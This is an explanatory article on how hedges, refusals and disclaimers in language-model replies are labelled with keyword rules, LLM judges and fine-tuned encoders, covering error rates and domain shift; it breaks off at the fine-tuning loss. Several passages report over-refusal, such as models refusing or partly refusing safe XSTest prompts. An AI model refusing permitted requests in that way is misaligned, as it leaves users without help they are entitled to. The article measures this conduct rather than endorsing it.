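# Sentence classifiers for hedging and refusal in language model outputs, and how well they transfer to new domains

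## What gets labelled in model outputs, and how the labels are used

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a user's prompt. Its replies often include passages that decline the request, soften a claim, warn about the model's limits or comment on the user's morals. Researchers count such passages to describe how the model behaves. One study can involve thousands of replies and many more sentences, so people usually label a sample by hand and use software to label the rest. A sentence classifier is software that takes one sentence and outputs a label such as "hedge" or "no hedge".

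Four labels matter most here, each with an invented example:

- A refusal declines all or part of a request, openly or by deflecting it: "I can't write that letter for you."
- A hedge weakens the writer's commitment to a claim: "This may cause drowsiness."
- A disclaimer is a caveat about the answer or its author: "I'm not a doctor, and this is general information only."
- A moralising remark passes judgement on the request or on the person who made it: "Reading a partner's messages is a betrayal of trust."

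A classifier needs a separate yes-or-no decision for hedging, refusal and disclaimers, because a sentence can have more than one of these labels. "I don't think I can help with that" is both a refusal and a hedge, and "As an AI, I can't give legal advice" is both a refusal and a disclaimer. Other sentences have only one label. "I can't help with that" is a refusal with nothing tentative in it, "This may cause drowsiness" is a hedge that still gives the user an answer, and "I'm not a lawyer, but the deadline is 30 days" contains a disclaimer but states the deadline without hedging.

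Published definitions differ on borderline cases. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines hedging language as words or phrases that soften a statement, such as "possibly". *Cross-Genre and Cross-Domain Detection of Semantic Uncertainty* (Szarvas, Vincze and colleagues, 2012) uses a broader category, uncertainty, which includes conditionals ("If it rains, we'll stay in") and statements that something is under investigation, neither of which softens a claim in the ordinary sense. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted statements that the model is not a medical professional as disclaimers, but not advice to consult a physician. Another team could reasonably count that advice too, and would then report a higher rate from the same replies.

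### How models word their refusals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, based a detailed scheme for labelling refusals on pragmatics, the study of what speakers do with words in context. Pragmatics treats a refusal as a threat to the listener's self-image, and people tend to soften that threat. A coder first decides whether the reply delivers the requested output fully, partly or not at all. If it delivers nothing, the coder records whether it gives no reason or cites a lack of capability, the provider's policy, or ethics. The coder then notes whether the refusal is explicit and which of eleven features it contains, including apologies, hedges, negative judgements of the request and references to the model's role ("I am not a doctor").

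Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, label the 3,200 replies. It classed 2,461 as refusals and found no hedge in any of these. Moralising was common. For 13 of the 16 models, 55% to 91% of refusals described the request as wrong, harmful or improper.

Hedges are probably rare in refusals of harmful requests, but the count of zero does not show that they never occur. Under the codebook, only hedges that soften the refusal itself count, and coders leave a feature out when they are unsure. The codebook also lists "I don't think I can do this" as a cue for both a hedge and an implicit refusal, and about a tenth of the refusals were implicit. The 77 refusals that people coded by hand contained no hedges either, so the check against human labels could not show whether GPT-5.5 would recognise one. Claude Opus 4.8 did mark one hedge when it coded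 the same validation set. The prompts also matter, because fewer than 1% of the refusals cited a lack of capability, which is where a hedge such as "I may not be able to do that" would be most natural.

### Sentences and whole replies

A reply can refuse in its first sentence and comply in the rest. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) allowed for this in *XSTest*, a test of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing time at an airport. They labelled replies by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which covers any mixture of compliance and refusal. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so counting partial refusals raises its refusal rate from 38% to 59.6%.

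The gap was widest for prompts containing figures of speech. Llama 2 fully refused 12% of them and partially refused 68%, typically by rejecting the literal meaning and then answering the intended question. A classifier that read only the opening sentence would have counted around 80% of the responses as refusals, although most of them included an answer.

The opposite error occurs when no single sentence states a refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) describes replies that offer general information but withhold the specific guidance the user wanted, without a phrase like "I'm sorry, I cannot". Every sentence could correctly be labelled "no refusal" even though the reply as a whole doesn't do what the user asked. Li and colleagues therefore tell coders to read the entire reply and judge what it delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then provide the content, or do the reverse.

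Even labels for whole replies depend on where the line between refusal and compliance is drawn. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) labels a reply that complies but adds a disclaimer as a partial refusal. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, so they would most likely label the same reply compliant.

Sentence labels are suited to measuring how often a model hedges and where in the reply, while whole-reply labels are suited to measuring whether the user got what they asked for. Researchers often convert sentence labels into reply labels by flagging any reply that contains a flagged sentence, but small errors then add up. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sentences and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of ordinary 20-sentence replies (1 − 0.99²⁰). Longer replies also have more chances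 to contain a real hedge, which is a reason to report hedges per sentence or per word when models differ in how much they write.

### What researchers do with the labels

The simplest measure based on these labels is the refusal rate, the share of prompts a model declines. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A gap that wide would show up even with a fairly poor classifier. On the prompts with the highest biological risk, nine of 18 models often gave partial help with caveats. A binary refusal rate doesn't capture these partial answers. When the prompts are safe, as in XSTest, the refusal rate measures over-refusal, meaning refusals of requests the model should have met.

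Researchers use hedge labels to measure how much confidence a model expresses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of the models' wrong answers. The models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but the difference was too small for readers to rely on hedges as a warning. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses an automated audit to look for disputed claims that a model states as settled fact. A reply scores 1 if a counter finds no hedging markers in it. Both papers treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of overconfidence, so any hedge the detector misses makes the model look more overconfident than it is.

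Labels are also used to compare models across versions and years. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of answers to health questions with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The evidence for a decline is convincing, since later versions from the same developers also tended to carry fewer disclaimers. Its size is less certain because the 2022 figure rests on a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of models changed from year to year. They identified disclaimers using a phrase search with manual review and reported no error rates for it.

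A high rate of hedging or refusal can be good or bad, depending on the setting. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of replies to people in crisis, uses scoring criteria that reward disclaimers, and the median model among 25 met only 8.3% of those criteria.

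### How labelling errors change a reported rate

Labelling mistakes affect every rate above. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 1,000 sentences, and careful human coders have established which of them are hedges.

| | Hedge | Not a hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The standard measures all come from this table.

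- The base rate is the share of sentences that truly are hedges: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are hedges: 80 / 120, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of hedges that the classifier flags: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73. It is high only when both are high.
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and it works for two human coders as well as for a classifier and a human.

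Kappa measures how much the classifier and the human coders agree beyond chance. They agree on 80 + 860 of the 1,000 sentences, so observed agreement is 0.94. If the classifier had assigned its 120 flags at random, expected agreement would have been 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69.

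Accuracy, here 94%, overstates how well a classifier performs when the class is rare. A program that never flagged anything would score 90% on these sentences, with a recall and a kappa of zero. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 matched the human labels in 96% of cases for one uncommon feature, a lengthy explanation before the refusal, yet kappa was only 0.55. For hedges, kappa was undefined because every label was negative, which makes chance agreement 1 and the formula zero divided by zero.

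The classifier in the table would report that 12% of sentences are hedges, when the truth is 10%. Its 40 false alarms outnumber its 20 misses. Had there been 20 of each, the reported rate would have been exactly right despite 40 wrong labels, which means that a correct total does not prove the labels correct. In general:

reported rate = recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-hedges that the classifier flags, here 40 / 900, or 4.4%. If a second model hedges in only 2% of its sentences, and recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, the classifier flags 0.80 × 2% + 4.4% × 98%, or about 6%, of that model's sentences. The first model hedges five times as often as the second, but the classifier flags its sentences only twice as often. Precision also drops, from 67% to about 27%, because hedges are rarer in the second model's output.

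*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) counts words such as "may" and "could" and calls the result an upper bound on hedging, since "may" can also give permission. The count misses hedges that use other words, such as "I suspect", so it is an upper bound only on hedging with the listed words.

To decide whether a chatbot is fit to deploy, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) at Singapore's government technology agency measure the share of its replies to hostile prompts that are safe. In some cases, they treat refusal as a practical sign of safety. Their paper, *Measuring What Matters*, advises organisations to "evaluate the evaluator", preferably against human labels, because the evaluator's accuracy directly affects the score.

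### Source and target domains

A classifier's error rates belong to the text on which someone measured them. The source domain is the kind of text that supplied the classifier's training examples, and the target domain is the kind of text to which researchers then apply it. Szarvas and colleagues use "domain" narrowly, for a field of knowledge such as medicine, and keep "genre" for style and form. Work on transferring classifiers generally uses "domain" for any systematic difference between two bodies of text, and that broader sense applies here. The differences most likely to matter for model outputs are these:

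- Topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on medication safety, in the counts by Sharma and colleagues. Word senses move as well: in mathematics "probable" is usually a technical term.
- Genre. In the biomedical texts that Szarvas and colleagues examined, conditional words such as "if" made up 9% of uncertainty cues in full papers and less than 1% in abstracts.
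- The model that wrote the text. Röttger and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals followed one short formula, while other models refused at length and in varied words.
- Language. One language may express uncertainty with an auxiliary verb where another uses only a word ending.
- Time. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, according to Li and colleagues, and by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. A classifier that had learned to look for "I'm sorry" would have lost its best clue within two years.

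Such differences can change the wording, the base rate or the labelling rule itself, which researchers call covariate shift, prior shift and concept shift.

### Three ways to assign the labels

A keyword rule assigns a label when a listed word, phrase or pattern appears in the text, for instance "refusal" whenever a reply contains "I cannot". It takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it cannot distinguish between senses of a word, and it misses refusals whose wording isn't on the list.

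A fine-tuned encoder is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that processes a whole text at once and is trained on labelled examples to classify it. RoBERTa-base, an English encoder from 2019 with about 125 million parameters (adjustable numerical values), is a common starting point.

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the text and written instructions and returns the label. It needs few or no training examples and can follow a long codebook, but it costs more per item.

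Researchers also combine methods. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* first ran a keyword filter, which classed about 72% of the replies as full refusals, and then used a language model to label the rest.

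## How keyword rules work and what they miss

A program that applies a keyword rule takes each sentence or reply through three steps:

1. Normalise the text, so that trivial differences don't block a match. Most programs convert capitals to lower case, and many also tidy up spaces and punctuation.
2. Search for every item on the list. An item may be a substring, meaning a fixed run of characters such as "i cannot", or a pattern that covers several wordings at once. Programmers usually write patterns as regular expressions, a notation in which "can(not|'t)" matches both "cannot" and "can't".
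3. Assign the label. A refusal rule typically needs only one match to label a text a refusal. Rules for hedging often count the matches and divide by the length of the text.

Apostrophes often cause missed matches in the first step. If a model writes "can’t" with a curly apostrophe, a list typed with straight ones won't match it. Some programs replace every symbol with a space, which turns "I can't" into "i can t". The list must then go through the same step, or its entry "i can't" will never match. The effect on results can be small. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), which includes a hand check of a refusal filter, treating all apostrophes alike raised the number of flagged replies in one dataset from 67 to 68, and the extra reply was not a refusal.

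### A published list and six test sentences

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, asked three language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and published the 19 phrases they used to detect refusals. The phrases fall into four rough groups:

- Apologies, such as "sorry" and "i apologize". The list also has "i'm sorry", which adds nothing because "sorry" already matches it.
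- Statements of inability: "i cannot", "i can't", "i'm not able" and its uncontracted form.
- Objections, such as "it is not appropriate" and "it's not ethical".
- Stock chatbot phrases: "as an ai", "language model" and "thank you for your understanding".

Here is what a plain search for these phrases does with six invented sentences, most of them chosen to cause trouble.

| Sentence | Matching phrase | Rule's label | Correct label |
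|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | "sorry", "i can't" | Refusal | Refusal |
| Preheat the oven to 180 degrees. | none | No refusal | No refusal |
| I cannot overstate how useful this is. | "i cannot" | Refusal | No refusal |
| A language model predicts the next word. | "language model" | Refusal | No refusal |
| I won't write that essay for you. | none | No refusal | Refusal |
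| That is a matter for your doctor. | none | No refusal | Refusal |

Editing the list fixes some of these errors and creates others. Adding "i won't" would catch the refused essay, but it would also flag "I won't go into every detail, but here is the outline". Deleting "language model" would remove one false alarm but miss refusals such as "Being a language model, I have no view on that". The sentence about the doctor is harder to classify because none of its words signals a refusal. It is a refusal only if the user asked a medical question and got nothing else in reply.

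Some rules accept a match only at the start of a reply, as in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025). The hand check in *Refusal Is Not Scored* suggests that this works well for whole replies. All 54 flagged replies that began with a listed phrase were refusals. Another 13 had the phrase further in, and four of those were false alarms, in which the phrase appeared within a substantive answer of 495 to 1,353 characters. Accepting only opening matches would have removed the four false alarms, but it would also have missed nine of the 63 real refusals.

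The restriction helps much less with single sentences, since "I cannot overstate how useful this is" also begins with a listed phrase. How much it helps also depends on the list. *No for Some, Yes for Others* includes "no," in its list, so a reply that opens with "No, you don't need a visa" would count as a refusal.

### Three ways a word list goes wrong

The same problems affect lists of hedges. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) compared keyword counts with a language model's labels on 32,625 sentences from 85 YouTube interviews with four public commentators. One word list covered emphatic language ("always", "never", "everyone"), another covered hedging ("maybe", "might", "risk"), and several others covered positive and negative content. The model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral.

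Chen looked at the individual disagreements for one speaker, the investor Ray Dalio. The emphatic list flagged 547 of his sentences. The model labelled 223 of them (40.8%) differently, 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral. Chen sorts the causes into three types.

Keyword rules ignore how words combine, a flaw known here as syntactic blindness. When Dalio said he could be "never absolutely totally confident", the list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty, although the phrase denies certainty. A rule that treats "cannot" as a sign of refusal would wrongly flag "I cannot overstate", because whether the phrase is a refusal depends on the verb after "cannot". A hedge list containing "uncertain" would likewise flag "There is nothing uncertain about this result".

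Polysemy blindness means the rule treats every sense of a word alike. In "a certain body", "certain" means "particular" and doesn't express confidence. Chen's own hedge list has the same weakness. It includes "risk", so it would count "Smoking raises the risk of stroke" as a hedge, and "could", which often describes past ability ("As a child she could swim").

Categorical absence means that the lists omit some relevant expressions entirely. "Almost" and "sort of" were on none of Chen's lists, so "almost everything" scored as emphatic because it contains "everything". The hedge list also lacked "I think", one of the most common hedges in English.

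Chen considers all three problems unavoidable in any method that counts words. That seems right for word sense but too strong for the other two. Chen's program already reverses the score of positive and negative words that follow "not", and a programmer could extend this rule to "never confident". Adding "I think" to the hedge list would catch many of the missing hedges, as Chen accepts, though the program still couldn't determine how much of a long sentence the phrase applies to. Distinguishing the senses of "certain" requires information from the surrounding words, which a fine-tuned encoder can use.

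Chen scored each month of interviews for negative, emphatic and hedged language and measured how closely the scores moved together, using Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. The main result is for Dalio, over 21 months. The correlation between his negative and emphatic language was 0.851 with keywords and 0.206 with the model's labels, and the lower figure was not significantly different from zero.

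| Speaker | Months | Negative and emphatic, keywords | Negative and emphatic, LLM labels | Negative and hedged, keywords | Negative and hedged, LLM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Dalio | 21 | 0.851 | 0.206 | 0.868 | 0.296 |
| Cathie Wood | 14 | 0.725 | −0.514 | 0.797 | 0.679 |
| Kenneth Rogoff | 10 | 0.917 | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Peter Zeihan | 12 | 0.932 | −0.223 | 0.883 | 0.722 |

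Chen concludes that the keyword correlation is an artefact of counting words, but part of it may come from an error in the published formula. The formula divides a month's total keyword count by the average length of an interview, when it should divide by the total length of that month's interviews. A month with five interviews therefore scores about five times as high on every list as a month with one, so scores on any two lists will tend to rise and fall together, whatever words the lists contain. The model's scores are shares of sentences, so they don't have this problem. If Chen's calculations followed the formula as printed, the drop from 0.851 to 0.206 reflects both better labels and a different denominator.

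The reference labels also come only from language models, with no sample labelled by a person. Chen repeated the labelling with GPT-5.4 on ten samples of 100 sentences and got similar average correlations, but two models can produce similar averages while disagreeing about individual sentences, and they can also share the same mistakes. The prompt told the model to choose "neutral" when unsure, which probably moved some mildly emphatic sentences out of the emphatic class. The three failure types are still easy to confirm by reading the examples, but they may occur at different rates in model outputs, since Chen's sentences come from spoken interviews.

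### A check against human labels

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, did compare a keyword rule with people. They drew 200 replies from 32 models answering a biosecurity benchmark. Two annotators labelled each reply as refusal or compliance and settled their disagreements by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 compliant replies. The authors then tested three automatic methods against these consensus labels:

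- a keyword rule that flags any reply containing one of 31 substrings, taken from HarmBench, a public test of how models handle harmful requests
- GPT-4o, prompted as an LLM judge without examples
- the SORRY-Bench judge, a smaller language model that its developers fine-tuned on human refusal labels

| Method | Agreement with consensus | Kappa | Precision on refusals | Recall on refusals | Refusal rate it would report |
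|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 77.5% | 0.54 | 93.0% | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 0.88 | 97.7% | 89.4% | 43% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 90.0% | 0.80 | 87.0% | 92.6% | 50% |

The last column follows from the precision and recall figures. The true rate in the sample was 47%. For comparison, the two annotators agreed on 90.5% of the replies before discussion (kappa 0.81).

About four of the keyword rule's 57 flags were false alarms, giving it a precision of 93%, higher than the SORRY-Bench judge's. But it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones that declined in indirect language, so it would have reported a refusal rate of 28.5% when the true rate was 47%. Someone who checked only the flagged replies would not have noticed this error, because finding missed refusals requires reading replies that the rule did not flag.

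The recall figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way because the sample contains only 94 refusals. It also has only about six replies per model, too few to show how recall differs between models. Such differences could do more harm than low average recall. If two models refuse equally often, but one apologises while the other changes the subject, a keyword rule will count more refusals for the one that apologises.

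Other checks have produced better and worse results, depending on the replies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching gave the same label as human annotators for 90.0% of replies to XSTest prompts, with a kappa of 0.80. That figure covers only the replies on which the annotators agreed, so it leaves out the hardest cases.

Keyword rules can also overstate the refusal rate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used patterns for statements of inability, references to policy, ethical disclaimers and warnings about misuse. Its rule agreed with the majority human label 80.0% of the time (kappa 0.60) and counted more refusals than people did. Some of the excess probably comes from the patterns for disclaimers and warnings, because a model can warn the user and still answer. The paper describes its refusal rates as upper bounds, but this holds only where false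 alarms outnumber misses, and that balance could differ between the groups of prompts being compared.

The worst results come from text in which refusals are rare. *CompOrca* (2026) labels the replies in OpenOrca, a large dataset for training models to follow instructions, and puts the share of noncompliant replies at 1.28%. It also tests a substring list published by Zou and colleagues in 2023. Of the replies the list flagged, 81% had been unanimously labelled compliant, and many of these were ordinary answers that contained "I cannot". The list also missed 94% of the noncompliant replies. An LLM judge supplied those labels, but recall was also low on human-labelled noncompliance, ranging from 0.4% to 17.0% across the published substring lists and refusal-trained classifiers that the paper tested.

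### When a rule is good enough

The low cost of keyword rules matters most in large studies. Quan and colleagues had about 20,000 replies to label and rejected GPT-4o as too expensive, even though it was the most accurate of their three methods. Researchers can also publish the whole keyword list in an appendix, so anyone can see which phrase produced a label. The same list gives the same labels years later, while a company can change or withdraw a hosted model. Even at settings meant to remove randomness, a hosted model may not return identical output each time.

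Rules work best when the texts use a narrow range of wording. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions about a chosen subject, such as the novelist Stephen King, while still answering questions about other people. They used a long regular expression to classify each output as a refusal or not, and rewarded the model accordingly. They report that the expression matched human judgement in over 95% of sampled training outputs, but don't give the sample size.

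That figure is high because the model's refusals were likely to use the wording that the rule matched. Before the reward stage, the authors had fine-tuned the model on refusals adapted from a set of stock "I don't know" answers, and the reward then favoured outputs that matched the expression. Even so, the paper labels five example outputs as matches or non-matches, and two of those labels appear to contradict the printed expression. For example, it lists "I cannot provide an answer to that" as a match, although the expression covers "can't provide" and not "cannot provide".

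The same expression would do badly on ordinary chatbot replies. One part matches "not" followed anywhere later in the text by one of several words, including "data" and "able". It would match "The drive is not full, so your data will fit", and a reply of several paragraphs is likely to contain some such pair by chance. Another part matches phrases such as "should check", so it would flag "You should check the oil every month". Agreement of 95% on short answers from specially trained models is therefore very weak evidence of how the expression would perform on long answers from other models.

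A restricted answer format helps too. Mallari and colleagues asked their models for a yes or a no. At first they searched for refusal phrases alone and got many false alarms, because the models often complained about the question and then answered it. They changed the procedure to run in this order:

1. Normalise the text and remove uses of "yes" and "no" that don't give an answer, such as "yes or no".
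2. Look for phrases that do give an answer, such as "leaning towards yes". If one is present, record that answer and stop.
3. Look for the refusal phrases. If one is present, record a refusal and stop.
4. Take the first "yes" or "no" in the text. If there is none, record a refusal.

Searching for answers before refusals dealt with the reluctant replies. The last step catches many refusals that use no listed phrase, because a reply with neither a "yes" nor a "no" hasn't answered the question. The authors inspected the results by hand and describe precision and recall as near-perfect, but give no figures. The method needs a short list of phrases that identify an answer, so it doesn't carry over to open-ended requests, where no such list can show that the model did what the user asked.

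### Rules followed by a judge

Many researchers use keyword rules for easy cases and an LLM judge for the rest. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, combined a list of 48 refusal phrases with reply length. Replies under 30 characters counted as refusals, and replies with substantive content and no listed phrase counted as compliance. When a listed phrase appeared with more than 200 characters of content, the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, used both the prompt and the reply to classify the reply as refusal, compliance or partial compliance. For example, one model wrote that it was not comfortable writing a mocking tweet, then offered at length to write a kinder one. The rule could not classify this reply, so it went to the judge, which labeled it a refusal.

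This arrangement corrects false alarms but leaves most misses uncorrected. A long reply that declines without using a listed phrase counts as compliance and never reaches the judge. In the sample from Quan and colleagues, the keyword rule matched no phrase in 143 of the 200 replies, and 41 of those 143 were refusals. A scheme that sent only matching replies to a judge would have missed all 41.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* divides the work the other way. The judge reads only the replies that match no keyword, so it can check them for indirect refusals. It never reviews the keyword filter's false alarms, so the quality of the list matters more. The researchers built their list from each model's most frequent replies and confirmed by hand that these were refusals. The whole procedure reached a weighted F1 (an average of the F1 for each class, weighted by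 class size) of about 0.92 against two annotators who labelled 500 samples. Agreement between the annotators had a kappa of 0.84.

How much reading this saves the judge depends on how formulaic the refusals are. The judge in that study read only about 28% of the replies. With Quan and colleagues' replies and keyword list, a judge would have had to read 71.5%.

The judge can also introduce errors. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) combined a search for refusal phrases with a judge based on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and had people check 500 of the labels. The judge had often mislabeled long, hedged and off-topic replies as refusals. Most of these errors were in replies from a few models. Correcting them reduced the "tax" that the paper attributes to safety training from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9 for one of these models, FANAR-1.9B, but only from 7.3 to 6.2 on average across all 26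 models.

The authors made that correction with another set of rules, designed to find replies that the judge had mislabelled. In the 500-reply sample, people disputed none of the 345 replies that these rules marked as clear refusals, and they confirmed 123 of the 138 marked as likely mistakes. The authors then applied the rules to the full set of replies, which was far too large to check by hand.

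## How a fine-tuned encoder labels a sentence

A fine-tuned encoder calculates each label from all the words in the sentence, so it can give "I cannot overstate how useful this is" and "I cannot help with that" different labels, which a rule that searches for "i cannot" can't do. The calculation depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these numbers by pre-training the encoder on a huge body of unlabelled text, then adjust them further by fine-tuning it on labelled examples.

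### From words to vectors

A tokeniser first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces that can spell out any text, so no word is ever unknown. The tokeniser usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. If it splits "overstate" into "over" and "state", the sentence has eight tokens: "I", "cannot", "over", "state", "how", "useful", "this" and "is". The tokeniser then adds a start marker and an end marker, which makes ten.

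RoBERTa-base represents each token as an embedding, a vector (an ordered list) of 768 numbers. It adds a vector for the token's position, because the next step would otherwise ignore word order. At this point the vector for "cannot" is the same as in "I cannot help with that", where it is also the second word.

### How "overstate" changes "cannot"

The ten vectors pass through twelve layers, each of which outputs ten new vectors of the same size. Within a layer, self-attention combines information from different positions. It multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, and then calculates:

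aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

- i is the position whose vector the layer is updating, while j and m run over all ten positions, including i.
- qᵢ is the query at position i, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j.
- qᵢ · kⱼ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It serves as a score for how much position j matters to position i.
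- d is the number of entries in each query and key. In RoBERTa-base it is 64, so the formula divides every score by 8, which keeps the scores in a moderate range.
- aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The weights for a given i are positive and add up to 1.
- oᵢ is the output for position i, a weighted average of all the values.

Softmax is the function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Papers usually write the calculation for all positions at once as softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Each layer of RoBERTa-base runs this calculation twelve times in parallel with different matrices, and each run is called an attention head. The layer combines the twelve outputs, adds the result to the old vectors and puts each position's vector through a small feed-forward network.

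A simplified example of the effect on "cannot" uses one head and three words: "I", "cannot" and the verb. Suppose that, after the division by 8, the query for "cannot" scores 0 with "I", 1 with itself and 2 with the verb. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the verb supplies about two thirds of what this head adds to the vector for "cannot". "Help" and "overstate" have different values, so the two vectors for "cannot", identical at the start, now differ. In the next layer, other positions can draw on the combination "cannot overstate" instead of on "cannot" alone. Real heads rarely follow such a clear pattern, because training, not a designer, determines what each one does.

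The verb comes after "cannot", so it can affect the vector for "cannot" only if attention covers later words as well as earlier ones. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the model on which Liu and colleagues based RoBERTa, uses the words on both sides in every layer. In a GPT-type model, which writes text from left to right, the vector for "cannot" depends only on "I" and "cannot", and "overstate" would affect only its own vector and those of later words.

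### From the first vector to a label

After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the vector at the start marker, here called h. The marker has no meaning of its own, so fine-tuning can turn its vector into a summary of whatever the label requires. A linear head converts h into one score, z = w · h + b, where w is a vector of 768 learned weights and b is a single learned number, the bias. The sigmoid function then converts the score into a number between 0 and 1:

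p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This example calculation for a refusal head uses made-up numbers and vectors of three entries instead of 768. The weights are w = (1.2, 0.8, −1.0) and the bias is −0.4.

| Sentence | h | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I cannot overstate how useful this is. | (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) | 0.6 − 0.8 − 2.0 − 0.4 = −2.6 | 0.07 |
| I cannot help with that. | (1.5, 0.5, −1.0) | 1.8 + 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 2.8 | 0.94 |

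Many classifiers instead output two scores, one for "refusal" and one for "no refusal", and apply softmax to the pair. The resulting probability of refusal is the same as the sigmoid of the refusal score minus the no-refusal score. Scores of −1.2 for refusal and 1.4 for no refusal differ by −2.6, so they also give 0.07. The head can have more than one layer. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026), which places political parties on scales, uses a two-layer head.

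The last step compares p with a threshold. The default is 0.5, but a developer can choose another value using labelled data held out from training. *HAV classifier (modernbert-base)*, a public classifier that picks out social media posts of high analytical value, comes with a threshold of 0.909 and a warning not to use 0.5. On the developer's validation data, the 0.909 threshold gave a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.50. This threshold suits someone who wants to read a few good posts, but it would distort a reported rate, because a classifier with those figures flags only about 61% as many posts as belong to the class (0.50 / 0.82). Anyone measuring how often a model hedges needs to choose a threshold at which false alarms and misses roughly balance, or correct the rate afterwards.

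The value of p can be read as a probability only if about 70% of the sentences with p near 0.7 are refusals, and likewise for other values. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this.

### Pre-training on masked words

RoBERTa's developers pre-trained it on about 160 gigabytes of English books, Wikipedia articles, news, stories and web pages. Nobody had to label this text, because the task was to restore words that the program had hidden:

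1. Choose 15% of the tokens in a passage at random.
2. Replace 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask marker and 10% with random tokens, and leave the other 10% as they are.
3. At each chosen position, have the model give a probability to every token in the vocabulary.
4. Adjust the model so that the original token becomes more probable.

The gap in "I cannot ... how useful this is" needs a verb such as "overstate" or "stress", while a likely verb in "I cannot ... with that" is "help". A model that fills both gaps well must produce different vectors for the two contexts, so pre-training has already largely separated the two uses of "cannot". Fine-tuning then links one of these uses to the label "refusal".

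Pretraining is also why a modest number of labelled sentences can be enough. Devlin and colleagues adapted BERT to a wide range of tasks by adding one output layer. For a single yes-or-no label on RoBERTa-base, a linear head adds 769 new parameters (768 weights and a bias), while the other 125 million or so start from pretrained values. A network that started from random values would also have to learn English from the labelled sentences.

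Liu and colleagues found that BERT did worse when pre-trained on pairs of single sentences than on pairs of longer segments. The single-sentence version scored 92.1% against 92.9% at classifying the sentiment of single sentences, and 82.9% against 84.0% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suspect that it couldn't learn how distant words relate. The gaps are small, but they suggest that long passages in pre-training help even when the classifier later handles only short inputs.

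The news articles in RoBERTa's pre-training text date from 2016 to early 2019, well before the public used chatbots such as ChatGPT. A phrase like "As an AI language model" was probably rare or absent in the pre-training text, so a fine-tuned classifier would have to learn its association with refusals and disclaimers almost entirely from the labelled examples.

### Fine-tuning and its usual settings

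Fine-tuning needs a measure of how wrong each prediction is. For a yes-or-no label, developers normally use binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

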